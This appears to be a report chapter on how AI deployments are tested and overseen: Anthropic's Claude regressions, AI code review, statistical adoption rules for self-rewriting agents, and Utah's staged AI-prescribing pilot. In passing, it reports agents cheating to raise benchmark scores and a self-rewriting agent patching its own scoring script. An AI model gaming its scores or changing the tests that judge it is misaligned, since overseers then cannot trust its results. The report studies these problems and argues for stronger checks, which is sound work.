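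On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent more of the ordinary requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share. A month earlier, the same change would probably have done no harm. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the servers could handle the load and reply on time.

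The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. One user could therefore be affected repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Misrouting was much less common for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

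Two more faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting on one type of chip made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other fault was a bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which an old workaround had been hiding. The workaround was for a problem engineers had found in December 2024. The most probable next token was sometimes dropped because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and identified different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025 engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

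Anthropic caught part of this quickly. Willison quoted a status notice that Claude Opus 4.1 had performed worse for 56.5 hours before a rollback. But the corrupted characters, apparently part of the same problem, continued to appear in Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

### Why canaries and benchmarks missed the routing error

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small canary groups first. It hasn't published the canary results, but a canary could easily miss the error. If, for example, Sonnet 4 failed 5 percent of requests on the right servers and 25 percent on the wrong ones, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would raise the overall failure rate only to 5.16 percent, and a canary would need about 295,000 requests per group to detect the rise reliably. Misrouting 16 percent would raise the failure rate to 8.2 percent, and 940 requests per group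 would be enough. The fault became easy to detect only after the load-balancing change. By then, the routing code was more than three weeks old, and the obvious comparison was between two ways of spreading requests.

Benchmarks that score only the finished task can also miss isolated mistakes, because Claude often recovers from them. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its earlier tests ran either elsewhere or too rarely. A benchmark can't detect a routing error if all its requests reach correctly configured servers.

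Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. These rules are worth having, but they make the company more dependent on user reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults were in the software and instructions around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes, which affected the coding agent Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents.

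| Change | Released | Reverted or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

**Reasoning effort.** Claude's effort setting controls how much it reasons before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests found that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three issues, but in this case they did find a loss of quality, which people at Anthropic judged acceptable. Users disagreed, and the company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

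A small average loss can also hide a large loss on hard tasks. If medium effort makes no difference to 90 percent of tasks but lowers success on the hardest 10 percent by 20 points, the average falls by only two points. Engineers who use Claude Code mainly for hard problems would then notice a much bigger drop than the average. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown by difficulty, so this is only a possible explanation. The company added notices showing users how to raise the effort level, but most stayed on the default.

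**Cleared reasoning.** Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires when a session sits idle, and resuming a long session then means processing everything again. To reduce that cost for customers, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug caused the software to keep clearing it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it lost track of why it had done things. The repeated clearing also caused more cache misses, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster.

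The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few automated tests wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how reasoning was displayed, and this suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

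Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, are common for some users. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on one computer and estimated that they took more prompting time than new ones. An automated test could have covered idle sessions without waiting an hour. It could have set a session's last activity to two hours ago, sent three messages and checked that the software cleared the reasoning only once.

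**Brevity.** Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so the company told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final reply. Anthropic released the instruction with the model after several weeks of internal testing showed no regression in the chosen evaluations. During the later investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the word limits.

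The original tests may have missed the loss because they didn't cover the affected tasks, as with Nowicki's billing tickets, or because they were too small. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that an independent tracker running 50 coding tasks a day needed four weeks of results, 1,400 in total, to distinguish a change of about 2.3 points from chance. The drop could also be a false alarm, since Anthropic hasn't said how many evaluations it ran, but the matching result on two models makes chance less likely. Removing one sentence had little downside, so it was sensible even on uncertain evidence.

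### Users' complaints as a detector

At least one of the three changes was live on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, but not every user was affected by the same ones. The caching bug did not affect people who finished every task in one sitting. Users who had manually selected high effort avoided the first change, to the default effort level, but could still lose Claude's reasoning after a break because of the bug. When Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, only some users would have seen an improvement. The company wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", and it had trouble distinguishing the first reports from the usual complaints.

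Counting complaints by type of session could have helped. Suppose Claude Code gets 1,000 complaints in an ordinary week, 50 of them about sessions that had been idle. If a bug triples the complaints about idle sessions, their count rises from 50 to 150, which is hard to miss, while the total rises only to 1,100, which could easily be a busy week. Anthropic would need to attach the software version, effort level and idle time to every complaint, but it wouldn't need to read the conversation.

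Some users did their own analysis. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing straight away. Tracking such habits can be more sensitive than counting finished tasks, because an agent's habits may change well before it starts failing outright. Laurenzo blamed updates from February, but the first change that Anthropic later confirmed came in March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that one of the February updates only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and didn't reduce it. The decline could easily have been real even if Laurenzo was wrong about its cause.

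Anthropic's staff were less likely to notice the decline because many of them used a build for testing new features instead of the one customers had. The company says it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Relying on users' reports is slow and expensive, and users who cancel their subscriptions stop sending them. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several said they had cancelled.

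In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, points out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. He wants vendors to acknowledge an investigation before they know the cause. This would probably also make complaints more useful, because users who know a fault is possible can send examples instead of rewriting their prompts.

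Complaints reveal only faults that annoy someone. Programmers notice when an agent forgets what it was doing, but the shop's customers are unlikely to report that the refund agent is too generous.

### AI code review as a release gate

Anthropic already had an AI reviewer when it released the caching bug. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in a proposed change, try to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The company ran the system on nearly every change, and the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect, which is a low rate of false alarms but does not account for the bugs it missed.

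After the incident, Anthropic reran Code Review on the faulty changes, this time with access to the other code repositories needed for full context. It found the caching bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug, so customers, at least, couldn't have used it to review such a change in time.

One bug is very little evidence of how good a reviewer is. If each model had an even chance of finding the bug on each run, this exact result would occur a quarter of the time. Anthropic doesn't report any repeated runs or say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised with the extra code. Anthropic also knew that the changes contained a fault, whereas a working reviewer has to find the few faulty changes among thousands of sound ones. The back-test does show that a newer model can catch a fault that several human and automated reviews missed. That is a good reason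 to try it as a reviewer, but not enough to justify removing the other checks.

Anthropic has since given AI review more power. In March, Code Review could comment on a change, but only people could approve it. By October, open findings from either the AI code review or the separate security review blocked a change to Claude Code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026). Another automated system rates each change's risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. For customers, though, Code Review's findings neither approve nor block a change by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

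The caching change might have received a low risk rating because it looked like a small efficiency improvement. A higher rating would only have added more human reviewers, and the people who reviewed the change had already missed the bug.

The related models in this process may also miss the same errors, a weakness Maiorano noted in his own tests. If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of bugs, together they miss fewer than 3 percent when their errors are independent, but still 30 percent when their blind spots are identical. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In 51 cases where a different company's model reviewed a change after Claude, it found a serious bug 29 times, including a refund counted twice after a payment timed out. These figures are rough because one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, some of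 the code changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were real. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. Even so, a second model seems well worth the cost for a change that moves money.

An AI reviewer that can block a change can hold it up for hours. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Anthropic also turns each incident into a test case and keeps an alteration to the reviewer only if it improves the score. This is much better evidence than a single back-test, though a reviewer tuned on old incidents may miss a new kind of bug.

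### Whether the promised changes work

In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same build as customers. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to test the effect of each line. Any change that might make Claude less capable would have a soak period (another name for bake time) and a gradual rollout.

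The wider evaluations would probably have stopped the brevity instruction, since they are how Anthropic found the problem. A gradual rollout would have suited the effort change, because users began complaining soon after it and Anthropic could have compared complaints from those with and without the new default. The caching bug is a harder case, but software could have counted the cache misses it caused. A canary that compared these counts in resumed sessions would have had a good chance of revealing the bug, even if nobody noticed that Claude had become forgetful.

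By October, Anthropic had at least part of this in place. Wang and colleagues describe how staff first try changes to Claude Code behind a switch that can quickly turn them off. The changes then go to customers who take the latest version, and later to those on a slower "stable" channel. Trying changes on staff first is useful, but those staff then run different software from customers, so Anthropic needs a second group of employees on the public build, as it promised in April.

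The best evidence of improvement is that, from June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. Customers may still not have seen fewer faults. If the team had reverted 5 percent of 1,000 changes in June and 3 percent of 2,000 in September, the number of reverts would have risen from 50 to 60. Like Meta's count of reverts, the share leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and noticing them was the difficulty in both 2025 and 2026. The number of days that a quality regression stays live would be a better measure. In the spring, regressions stayed live for 34, 15 and 4 days.

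One later fault lasted less than ten hours. *Incident History*, a copy of Claude's public status log, records that some answers with a required format got worse on 22 April and that Anthropic had resolved the problem by early 23 April. Anthropic fixed this fault much faster than in March, but the fault began before Anthropic published its promises and affected a narrow, well-defined feature, so the quick fix can't show that the reforms work.

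### What companies using the Agent SDK could have seen

If the shop had built its refund agent on the Agent SDK, pinning the model would not have protected it, because the model hadn't changed. Anthropic's API, the direct connection to the model, was unaffected, but agents built with the SDK got worse. Anthropic explained the effort change in a message inside Claude Code, but nobody would be there to read it while an agent answered customers overnight. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who warns that in automated work, quality drops can go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

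The shop could also have read Anthropic's public changelog. At the end of April, the changelog listed table formatting fixes alongside a fix for commands that ran outside their sandbox without asking permission. A deployer has to read every line to find the few that matter, and even then learns of a bug only after the vendor has found it.

Anthropic shipped its fixes in numbered releases, so the shop could presumably have pinned the toolkit's version and tested each new one before adopting it. But a pinned version from early April would have kept the caching bug after Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The shop's own logs would have been a better source of warning. Tracking how often the agent looked up an order before paying a refund, and how many tokens each conversation used, could have revealed a change in its behaviour each day, before Anthropic explained it.

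## Agents that rewrite themselves: a statistical test for adoption

Anthropic keeps a change to its AI code reviewer only if the reviewer's score on past incidents goes up. Some agents apply much the same rule when they change themselves, up to hundreds of times in a row, with nobody checking between attempts.

These systems usually work in a loop. The agent works through a set of tasks, and software records the failures. A language model uses those failures to revise the agent's current instructions, and the revised version is called the *candidate*. Software scores the candidate. If the candidate scores higher than the current version, it replaces that version and the loop starts again. Most of these systems leave the model unchanged and change the instructions, memory, tools or surrounding code. The refund agent could arrive at the late-parcel sentence this way. Its failures would include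 many cases where customers gave up when it asked for proof, and an instruction to stop asking would fix all of them.

### Two agents that propose their own changes

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses software to rewrite its customer-support agent's instructions about once a week. A language model first writes a batch of prompts from the company's business rules. The software scores each prompt, keeps the best ones, combines them in pairs, alters the results slightly and scores them again. It rejects any prompt that breaks a business rule, however well the prompt does otherwise. The winning prompt must still pass regression checks and a staged rollout, and software decides whether to deploy it or roll it back.

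In a two-week trial, LinkedIn gave half its users the original agent, with handwritten instructions, and the other half the self-rewriting system. The share of product questions resolved without a human was 33.7 percent with the original agent and 42.7 percent with the self-rewriting system. Completed cancellations were 61.9 and 66.6 percent, respectively, and correct routing to a human team was 38.2 and 68.8 percent. The self-rewriting system also looked up help articles differently, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rewritten instructions.

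There was much less evidence inside the loop. The one search for which the paper gives scores tested prompts on 30 cases, and the best result rose from 20 correct to 22. A prompt no better than the old best would get at least 22 right by chance about 29 percent of the time. LinkedIn's real protection was the live trial, which covered more than 40,000 conversations per group for product questions alone.

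AIDE², from the company Weco AI, changes program code as well as instructions. People give this research agent some code and a measurable goal, and it searches for improvements. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this search to the agent's own code. Over eight days, a hand-built agent of the same design proposed 99 rewrites. Seven replaced the current version, and the average grade on hidden test data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. To be adopted, a rewrite only had to beat the best grade so far, by any margin.

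The gains held up on four benchmarks not used for selection, where the final version matched or beat the company's hand-built agent. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of cases in which the agent cheated, by raising its score without a matching real improvement, fell from 55 to 32 percent. So even a very simple adoption rule can produce real progress. But Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can misdirect the search, because a worse version that gets a lucky grade becomes the starting point for every later rewrite.

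### How useless changes pass

Repeated proposals lead to false passes, just as repeated looks at a canary lead to false alarms. If the refund agent proposes 50 useless changes and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92 percent. Few self-rewriting agents use a test that strict. If the scores are noisy, the rule "keep it if the score rose" can pass a useless change almost half the time.

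The number of attempts is only part of the problem. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that choosing the best of several candidates also favours the luckiest. Reusing the same test tasks makes this worse, because the agent fits its next proposals to its earlier results. If one test conversation is about a parcel held at customs, an instruction about customs will raise the score even if no customer mentions customs again.

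*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) measured how often this happens. Small language models solved school maths problems while another model proposed changes to their instructions, and the agents adopted a change if it raised the score on the same 40 problems. No large improvement was available, but the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of those brought no gain on 120 new problems. The weakest model ended 4.9 points below where it started, while the other two showed no clear loss.

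The scores also overstate the agents' accuracy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports that agents that reused 16 test items finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 items kept out of the loop. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for an earlier coding agent, whose best self-written version solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used for selection but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. That was still about double the original agent's 14.2 percent.

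### Lonkar's adoption rule

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November 2026, the independent researcher Subodh Lonkar lets the agent propose whatever it likes but takes the decision to adopt out of its hands. A candidate goes through these steps:

1. The shop freezes the candidate, so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it.
2. The shop draws fresh tasks that played no part in writing the candidate, and runs both versions on the same ones.
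3. On at least one main objective, the candidate must beat the current version by a margin $\delta$ that the shop set in advance.
4. On every protected ability, it must not fall more than a margin $\varepsilon$ below a fixed older version, the *reference*.
5. It must obey every rule on such things as permissions, data access and spending. No score can make up for a breach.
6. Only then does it enter a canary, during which it can't change itself.

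For the refund agent, the main objective might be the share of conversations resolved correctly, with $\delta$ at 2 points. The protected abilities might be paying the right amount and passing difficult customers to staff, with $\varepsilon$ also at 2 points. One of the fixed rules would be that the agent can't raise its own refund limit.

If the agent revises a candidate after seeing its results, the revision counts as a new candidate and must be tested on fresh tasks. Lonkar also distinguishes a candidate that fails from one with inconclusive evidence. The current version stays in use in both cases, but an inconclusive result may justify a larger test of a similar idea.

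### From an observed gain to a lower bound

The margins apply to the candidate's true performance, which the shop can only estimate. The rule therefore compares each margin with a lower bound that the true difference is very unlikely to fall below.

Each version gets a score between 0 and 1 on every task. The difference between the two scores, candidate minus current version, is between −1 and 1. Call the average difference over $n$ tasks $\bar d$ and the true average $\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result in probability theory, limits how often an average of independent values can exceed its true mean by $u$ or more. If the values lie in a range of width $w$, then

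$$P(\bar d-\mu \geq u) \leq e^{-2nu^2/w^2}$$

Here $w$ is 2, so the right-hand side is $e^{-nu^2/2}$. Setting it equal to the permitted error $a$ and solving for $u$ gives

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/a)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 tasks and a 5 percent error, $u$ is about 0.077. Suppose a language model acting as judge passes the current version on 600 of the 1,000 conversations and the candidate on 850. The observed gain is 0.25, and the lower bound is 0.173.

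The inequality holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the scores stay in the range and the tasks are independent. Conversations with the same customer are not independent, so the shop should sample customers rather than messages.

### Correcting for a lenient judge

The calculation so far assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge favours the candidate's replies because they are longer, part of the 0.25 comes from that bias.

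Lonkar's remedy is to draw a second fresh sample of $m$ tasks and have the judge and a more trusted procedure each score both versions on it. For the shop, the trusted procedure could be grading by staff who don't know which version they are scoring. For each task, the shop subtracts the gain in the staff's scores from the gain in the judge's scores. The average of these differences, $\bar v$, estimates how much the judge overstates the candidate's gain.

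Each of the two gains is between −1 and 1, so their difference is between −2 and 2. The width is now 4, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}$$

where $c$ is the permitted error for this step. For 1,000 tasks and a 5 percent error, the allowance is about 0.155, twice the earlier one because the range is twice as wide. Both constants agree with the paper. The complete lower bound is

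$$L=\bar d-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/a)}{n}}-\bar v-\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}$$

If the judge overstated the gain by 0.01 on average, the candidate's lower bound is

$$0.25-0.077-0.01-0.155=0.008$$

The candidate's observed gain is 25 points, but its guaranteed gain is less than one point, so it misses its 2-point margin. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because each allowance can fail 5 percent of the time and the pair up to 10 percent. Limiting the combined failure rate to 5 percent would raise the allowances to 0.086 and 0.172.

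The shop has to repeat the calibration for every candidate, because a new version may write in a style that the judge treats differently.

### One error budget for every candidate

Fifty candidates would each get a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, which is the problem the rule is meant to solve. Lonkar therefore sets one total error $\alpha$ for the agent's whole life and divides it up. The chance that any of several errors happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the shares only need to add up to $\alpha$. With $R$ tests per candidate, each test of candidate number $j$ gets

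$$a=c=\frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2j^2R}$$

The sum of $1/j^2$ over all positive whole numbers is $\pi^2/6$. The comparisons therefore use at most half of the error budget $\alpha$, and the calibrations at most the other half, however many changes the agent proposes. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the chance that any candidate ever passes the statistical tests while truly missing a required margin is at most 5 percent. The count must never restart, because the agent could then get a new error budget by failing often enough.

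Later candidates need stronger evidence. With three tests and $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the error probability is set at about 0.5 percent for each test of the first candidate and a hundredth of that for each test of the tenth. On samples of 1,000, the two allowances are 0.103 and 0.206 for the first candidate and 0.141 and 0.281 for the tenth. The candidate with the observed gain of 0.25 would have a lower bound of about −0.07 even if it came first.

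Lonkar acknowledges that most of these parts predate the paper. *SGM* (Wu et al., 2025) had already proposed a global error budget for agents that modify themselves. Lonkar's newer contribution is to combine that budget with a separate calibration for each candidate and a limit on slow decline.

### How small permitted losses add up

Permitted losses can add up, like the slight regressions that a canary misses. If the refund agent pays the right amount in 95 percent of cases and each new version may be 2 points worse than the one before, ten adoptions could bring the figure down to 75 percent. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference prevents this. As long as the lower bounds hold, the figure can't fall below 93 percent, however many versions the shop adopts.

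But a reference goes out of date, for instance when the shop starts selling something new. Lonkar allows a replacement if it passes a *bridge test* against the old reference, with its own permitted loss $\rho$ and a share of the same error budget. Let $Q(A)$ be the true score of the current version on one protected ability, and $Q(A_0)$ the score of the original reference. After $K$ replacements,

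$$Q(A)-Q(A_0)\geq-(\varepsilon+\rho_1+\rho_2+\dots+\rho_K)$$

If each test permits a loss of 2 points and the shop has replaced the reference five times, the permitted losses total 12 points. Correct payments could therefore have fallen from 95 to 83 percent.

This is an upper limit, and most versions may lose nothing. The formula doesn't stop the decline, but the shop can use it to calculate in advance how much decline it has agreed to. It would be sensible to add a lifetime cap of, say, 4 points, after which the shop has to show that a new reference is at least as good as the old one.

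### The simulation

Lonkar tested the rule only on simulated scores. No real agent has used it, and the paper says so plainly.

Each simulated campaign had ten candidates, and each candidate had an even chance of being good or harmful. The good ones truly gained 0.25 and the harmful ones truly lost 0.10, while the required margin was 0.05. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of sample size and judge. These are the results with 5,000 tasks for the comparison and 5,000 for the calibration:

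| Judge overstates the gain by | Campaigns that accepted a harmful candidate, no calibration | Same, with calibration | Good candidates accepted, with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |

Without calibration, the rule accepted every good candidate. With calibration it needed 20,000 tasks in each sample to do the same.

Calibration was decisive only because the judge was extremely lenient. A judge that adds 0.25 makes a loss of 0.10 look like a gain of 0.15, well above the margin, so almost any harmful candidate passes. This explains why 2,997 of the 3,000 uncalibrated campaigns adopted one. The other three probably contained no harmful candidate, since about three in 3,000 would contain none by chance. A judge that adds only 0.10 makes the same candidate look neutral, and the uncalibrated rule rejects it.

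The share of good candidates accepted, shown in the last column, varies more than expected. Calibration subtracts the judge's leniency, so leniency should barely affect this share, which a normal approximation puts at roughly two in three in every row. The paper doesn't explain the spread, so the three percentages call for some caution. The harmful-candidate counts match what the formulas predict.

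Lonkar also deliberately broke one assumption by having the judge overstate gains by 0.25 in the comparison but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. This could happen if staff calibrated the judge on easy conversations. All 3,000 campaigns then accepted a harmful candidate, even with 100,000 tasks in each sample.

### When the tasks change

The guarantee covers only the mix of tasks from which the shop drew its samples. A version that passed in October may do badly in December, when far more parcels are late. Lonkar suggests suspending automatic adoption when the mix changes materially and drawing a new sample. The shop also can no longer simply add up the permitted losses, because a 2-point loss on last year's conversations and a 2-point loss on this year's measure different things.

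The candidate can itself cause the shift. If customers learn that the refund agent no longer asks for proof, more of them will claim that a parcel never came. No sample from before the release contains those claims. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a test that subtracts a penalty for this kind of change, although the paper doesn't prove the combined method safe. A slow canary would also help, provided it lasts long enough for customers to learn about the change.

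### The cost in data, and cheaper tests

To have a very good chance of accepting a candidate whose true gain exceeds the margin by 10 points, the shop would need 16,913 fresh tasks for the comparison and 67,651 for the calibration, or 84,564 in total, for each test of the first candidate. Each test of the hundredth would need 231,929. These figures use the correct formula, although one intermediate line in the paper's derivation omits a factor of two.

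The shop has 1,000 conversations a day, so testing the first candidate would take 85 days, even if the same conversations served all three tests. If staff needed a minute to grade each pair of replies, the calibration would take one person about 28 weeks, and few companies would do all this for a reworded instruction.

These figures are worst-case because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a judge that is wrong about both versions, in opposite directions, on every task. If the judge and staff disagreed on one verdict in ten, a normal approximation would put the calibration allowance for 1,000 tasks near 0.02 instead of 0.155. The approximation gives no strict guarantee, but Lonkar points to bounds that use the measured variation and do give one. Where software can compare a payment with the amount due, the shop may not need a language model as judge or the calibration it requires.

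Sun and colleagues found a way to reuse one test set. The agent learns only whether its candidate passed, not its score or which tasks it failed. Earlier results can then influence later candidates only through a list of yes-or-no decisions, and the method divides its error budget among all the lists that could have occurred. This makes the threshold stricter. In the tenth round, after two adoptions and with one candidate per round, a candidate would have to win about 75 of 100 tasks on which the two versions disagree, compared with 59 for a single test at 5 percent.

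In their experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest. Under the usual adoption rules, up to 20.7 percent of adopted changes were false improvements. With the new method, none were, and the final program was about as accurate as the best alternatives. Withholding detailed results from the agents seems to matter, since *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that agents found tricks specific to the test set when they could see results for individual items and were told to maximise the score.

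Shawn's test saves data by stopping early. It uses only the tasks on which exactly one version succeeds and treats each as a bet on the candidate. The balance starts at 1, grows by half when the candidate wins and halves when it loses. The candidate is adopted if the balance reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or more if it loses any. A useless candidate has at most a 5 percent chance of being adopted. But this limit applies to each candidate separately, so testing 100 useless candidates could still lead to five false adoptions.

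A stricter test doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. When Hu and Tang compared several adoption rules over whole runs, none beat keeping whichever version scored higher. On one task, a standard paired test rejected good changes as well as bad ones, losing 7 points of real improvement with a small model and 12 with a larger one. That is a serious objection if the aim is to find the best agent as fast as possible and mistakes do no harm. But a refund agent's mistakes cost money, so the shop should accept slower progress in exchange for fewer harmful versions.

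Hu and Tang also suggest scoring the original and current versions on 64 tasks that the loop has never used, a check small enough for any operator to run. This removes the exaggeration in the reported gain on average. A single estimate is still off by about 6 points, so the check can show that a reported 20-point gain isn't real, but it can't confirm a 3-point gain.

### What people still have to decide

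Someone has to choose the objectives, the protected abilities and the margins before any results arrive. The late-parcel sentence would fail the test only if someone had protected the rate of undeserved refunds. That rate takes two weeks to measure, so fresh tasks from this morning can't show it.

Average scores can also hide rare, serious errors. If a candidate pays the wrong person once in 1,000 conversations, its average score falls by 0.001, which none of these tests would detect. Lonkar recommends hard limits for such events and says a learned classifier should not be the only thing enforcing them. High-impact changes should still go to a person, as in AWS's tiers, and the shop should define "high-impact" before it sees the candidate's score.

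The agent must also have no way to change its own test. One of AIDE²'s hidden scoring scripts crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final version of the agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and it seems to have been one. But a rewrite that can repair its scoring can also loosen it, and reviewers couldn't tell which had happened from the grade alone.

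Some operators leave the final decision to a person. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) describes an agent that helps maintain a system for writing low-level code for Ascend AI chips. The agent reads new test results, looks for repeated failures and proposes code changes with supporting evidence, and human maintainers decide whether to merge them. However, the agent can write directly to a shared knowledge base that serves as the system's fast memory. Those notes can also change the system's later behavior, so they need at least some of the same scrutiny.

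A statistical test could make the reviewer's job manageable. AIDE² produced 99 proposals in eight days, but a reviewer who saw only those that passed would have had seven to read. Even those seven might be hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the final agent account for its performance, and when they replayed one of its new safeguards against lucky high scores, they found that it had never changed a choice.

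## Approval that loosens in stages: medical AI in Utah and at the FDA

An organisation can begin by having people review everything an AI system does, then relax that review as evidence accumulates. Utah is taking this approach in its test of an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can instead approve a range of future changes to a device in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass.

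### Three stages of review in Utah

Nolla Health, a company in New York, announced its Utah pilot on 5 October 2026. Adults in the state can use its app to verify their identity, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the app then produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes and, if appropriate, a first prescription. Utah added two other AI pilots at about the same time. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans.

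| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

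The first stage is action approval with two approvers. From the second stage on, patients receive prescriptions before anyone has checked them, so the state relies on its judgement of the whole system.

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription or send the case to a person. A company that misses a target can't advance, and missing it doesn't extend the company's timeline.

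Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Nolla signed the 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nolla must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. The state can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The agreement forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

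Going back to full review could be difficult once the service is large. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and each review takes five minutes, sampling 10 percent takes about eight hours of physician time a month, while reviewing everything takes 83. Unless Nolla keeps extra physicians available, patients will have to wait or reviewers will have to hurry. Full review also doesn't help patients who already have the wrong cream, so somebody would need to contact them.

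The pilot has no public results yet. Given the minimum lengths of the earlier stages, the third stage can't start before the last days of December 2026.

### What 100 and 500 patients can reveal

The formula for a canary's chance of revealing a rare failure applies here too.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
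| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

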